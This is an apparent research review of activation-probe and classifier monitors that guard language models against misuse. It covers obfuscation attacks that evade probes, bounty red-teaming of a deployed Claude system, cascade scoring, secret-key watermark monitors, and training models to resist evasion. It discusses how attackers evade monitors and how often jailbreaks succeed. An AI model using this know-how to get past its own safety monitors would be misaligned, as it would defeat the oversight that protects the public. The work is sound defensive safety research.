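Measuring how much obfuscation reduces a model's performance requires a task where a drop would be noticeable. Harmful requests don't suit this because a jailbroken model already scores near the top on the usual grading of harmful answers. Bailey and colleagues chose SQL instead because its answers are easy to check. They asked Gemma-2-2b questions about a database, ran the code it wrote, and compared the results with those of a reference query.

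In another experiment, each monitor averaged its scores over the first n of the model's 26 layers, so a larger n meant that signs of SQL had to stay hidden in more layers. The model still wrote SQL, but it was often wrong, and correct answers became rarer as n rose. This happened with all four monitors. Two read ordinary activations and two read the features of a sparse autoencoder, and accuracy fell slightly more with the autoencoders.

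One explanation is that many internal states can lead a model to write something that looks like SQL, while fewer can lead it to the right query. The correlation doesn't prove this, because a disturbance of similar size but unrelated to SQL might also have made a 2-billion-parameter model less accurate.

The result may not extend to simple harmful requests. Writing a threatening message or repeating a known fact takes little reasoning, and about 90% of jailbreaks still worked when attackers evaded the harmfulness probes. The loss of accuracy from hiding should matter most for long technical tasks, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. Even on those tasks, an attacker can ask repeatedly. If hiding cut the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 20%, ten independent attempts would still produce at least one correct answer 89% of the time. This helps an attacker who can test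 the answers, which is easy with SQL but slow and dangerous with instructions for a chemical weapon.

Jailbreaks that disguise text also make models less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions. Its accuracy was 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Since guessing gives 25%, the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second about half. These attacks targeted text classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about activations, but the loss varied widely between them. Attackers can choose the method that reduces capability least, so defenders should plan for the smallest loss anyone has found. Bailey and colleagues leave open whether better attacks could avoid the loss even on complex tasks.

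### What the attacker can see

The strongest evasion results are for attackers with full access to the model's internals. When Bailey and colleagues restricted that access, attackers evaded the monitors only partly and fewer jailbreaks succeeded. These attackers could still see the monitor's scores, whereas a deployed service often reveals only whether it blocked a request.

Tests with full access are still useful because they show what could happen if a company's model or monitor leaked. They are less relevant to an open model on a user's own computer, because the user can run it without a monitor. The difficult case in between is a company that offers an open model as a service and keeps its monitor private. Outsiders can then study a copy of the model for as long as they like, but not the monitor.

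A company also decides how much its monitor reveals. Blocking an answer prevents harm but shows the user that the attempt failed, so a persistent attacker can learn from each refusal. A monitor that silently flags conversations for later review gives no such feedback, but the user already has the answer by the time anyone reads the flag.

### Red-teaming a deployed system

The best evidence about attackers with realistic access comes from Anthropic's production system, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a probe and a text classifier. Cunningham and colleagues gave red-teamers access through the API that ordinary developers use, along with practice questions and their grading criteria. The red-teamers, who could earn up to $35,000, had to find one strategy that would make the model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

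A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, the red-teamers found one, which took 30 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight in that much detail.

This test covered the whole system. An attack had to get past the model's own refusals as well as the monitors, so the result does not show how the probe would perform alone. It also cannot establish that adding the probe made the system more secure. An earlier cascade of two text classifiers had five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 on average, with a 48% chance of one or none. Even at the higher rate of Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers, the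 chance would be about 12%. The comparison is weaker still because these calculations treat attempts as independent, while one person's attempts usually resemble each other. The saving in computation is clearer, since the production system needed about an eighth as much as the text-only cascade.

The absence of a universal jailbreak needs similar caution. Bounty participants had found none for the text-only cascade either, but expert red-teamers outside the program did, using automated tools and substantial effort. Anthropic also found during development that ordinary software bugs could act as jailbreaks no matter how good the classifiers were.

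Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind are less optimistic. Their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they cite work arguing that doing so may be impossible. Differences between the two companies' defenses make their findings easier to reconcile. The DeepMind probes read only the prompt, at a single layer, and had to separate cyberattack requests from legitimate security work that closely resembles them. Anthropic's probe reads both the prompt and the answer, at every layer, and is backed by a text classifier.

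The companies also count failures differently. DeepMind counts every harmful prompt that gets through as a miss, while Anthropic's main measure counts only universal jailbreaks, meaning single strategies that work on at least six of eight questions. If a strategy had an even chance on each question, independently of the others, it would work on six or more only 14% of the time. A system can therefore let many individual attacks through and still have few universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's measure suits assessing the danger from weapons projects that need answers to many questions, but it could understate the danger from cyberattacks, where one good answer may be enough. Google has drawn on this research to put misuse probes into Gemini, its public chatbot.

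### Cascades and ensembles

Changing the probe can help, and Bailey and colleagues recommend monitors that read the answer and cover many layers, but such changes have not been enough so far. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), a probe on a Llama model's responses caught every attack of two adaptive kinds but only 65% of attacks aimed at the probe itself. A developer who expects some attacks to get past any probe can add a different kind of monitor.

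Anthropic's production system does this in two stages:

1. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a text classifier reads the exchange too.
3. The system combines the two scores and refuses if the result is high enough.

Both scores are logits, the values before the sigmoid. The combined score is

score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the result is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65. The classifier's negative score lowers the total, but not enough to cancel the probe's alarm. A classifier score of −3 would have brought the total down to −0.25.

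The first threshold can be low because crossing it only sends the exchange to the classifier, which doesn't affect the user. Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic for a month. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%, which is fewer than one in a hundred of the escalated exchanges. Acting alone at the same threshold, the probe would have refused all of that 5.5%. The text-only cascade had a slightly lower refusal rate, 0.036%, so using the probe to save computation may have led to a few more refusals.

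Combining scores works best when the monitors make different mistakes. Suppose that each monitor's logit contains a random error with a variance of 1, and that ρ is the correlation between the two errors. The variance of the error in the combined score is then

0.55² + 0.45² + 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 × ρ = 0.505 + 0.495ρ

If two monitors' scores each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, their average has a variance of 0.95, hardly better than one monitor. With a correlation of 0.3, the variance falls to 0.65, because a correct score from one monitor more often offsets a bad score from the other. This would explain why Anthropic gained more by pairing a text classifier with a probe than with another text classifier. The researchers chose the weights for that comparison on the same attacks they used to measure success, which may slightly exaggerate the result, although equal weights did almost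 as well.

In a cascade, the second stage never examines an exchange that the probe scores below the threshold, so the system can't catch a larger share of attacks than the probe escalates. If the probe escalates 95% of ordinary attacks but only 10% of those by an adaptive attacker, even a perfect classifier leaves 90% of the adaptive attacks undetected. Running the classifier on every exchange, as a full ensemble does, would remove this limit but also most of the compute savings.

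A precaution that takes less compute would be to send the classifier a random sample of the low-scoring exchanges. If an attacker got 100 harmful exchanges past the probe, there would be a 63% chance that the classifier would examine at least one of them with a 1% sample. This would stop few attacks directly, but it could show the operator that the probe was failing.

The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested uses two thresholds to allow prompts with very low probe scores, flag those with very high ones, and send the rest to a language model. Their best version with Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about one-fiftieth as much as using Flash on every prompt. Sending Flash more prompts than this version did raised the error again, so it was better to keep the probe's decisions for the most extreme scores. But this cascade also allows low-scoring prompts without having the language model check them.

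### A monitor with a secret key

An ordinary probe looks for a pattern the model already has, and someone with a copy of the model can train a similar probe. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the model a new pattern that only its provider knows.

The provider uses a secret key to generate a random direction for each of several layers. It then fine-tunes the model so that activations point towards these directions during harmful answers and away from them during harmless ones. A penalty for changing the model's output probabilities keeps its behavior close to the original. At each token t of an answer, the monitor computes

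c_t = Σ_l cos(h_t,l, k_l)

where h_t,l is the activation at layer l and k_l is the secret direction. It then averages these values over the answer, giving later tokens more weight because harmful content usually becomes more explicit as an answer goes on. If four tokens have values of 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.4, with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the score is 2.2/10 = 0.22. An unweighted average would be 0.15.

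Keeping the key secret helps because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two of them typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. An attacker who builds a copy of the monitor with a different key therefore learns little about the direction the real monitor uses.

The researchers assume that the attacker knows the method and can query the protected model without limit, but doesn't have the key and can't see whether the monitor raised an alarm. These assumptions fit a monitor that raises alarms silently. If the service blocks flagged answers, each refusal gives the attacker information, and the researchers make no claim about that case.

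The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, with every monitor set to a 1% false positive rate. Adaptive attackers without the key evaded the watermark monitor 37% of the time on average, compared with at least 79% for two text classifiers and an ordinary probe. The ordinary probe did worst, at 93%, even though it was trained on the same data and layers as the watermark monitor. This supports the researchers' view that keeping the key secret made the watermark monitor harder to evade.

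A defender should not rely on the 37% figure. The watermark monitor missed 68% of harmful answers when the same type of attack ignored the monitor, so adapting to the wrong key hurt the attacker. The two tests selected their prompts differently, but a sensible attacker would use whichever approach worked better. Missing 68% is still an improvement on the better text classifier, which missed 88%, but a much smaller one than the comparison of 37% with 79% suggests.

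Unlike an ordinary probe, the method also changes the model. Average scores fell by 2.2 percentage points on a coding benchmark and by 1.7 on school mathematics problems, but hardly changed on a general reasoning benchmark. Replacing a leaked key would require fine-tuning the model again.

### Training the model to be easier to monitor

Retraining a monitor on its failures had not made it robust, so Bailey and colleagues also tried training the model instead. They kept a linear probe fixed and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to keep its harmful activations recognizable to the probe even under attack.

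The training increased the computing time needed for evasion from about ten minutes to about ten hours on a single graphics processor. The attack still reduced the probe's recall to zero, but only 35% of jailbreaks worked, down from 95% before the training. The researchers expect that a more determined attacker could succeed more often.

Ten hours of processor time is cheap. If renting the processor cost $3 an hour, the attack would cost $30. But the estimate assumes full access to the model, and the same training might protect a model better in a service that hides its activations and limits how often users can try. Bailey and colleagues want future work to measure how the cost of evasion changes as models grow and as attackers and defenders spend more. If the cost of evasion rises much faster than the cost of the training, developers could make evasion too expensive for most attackers.
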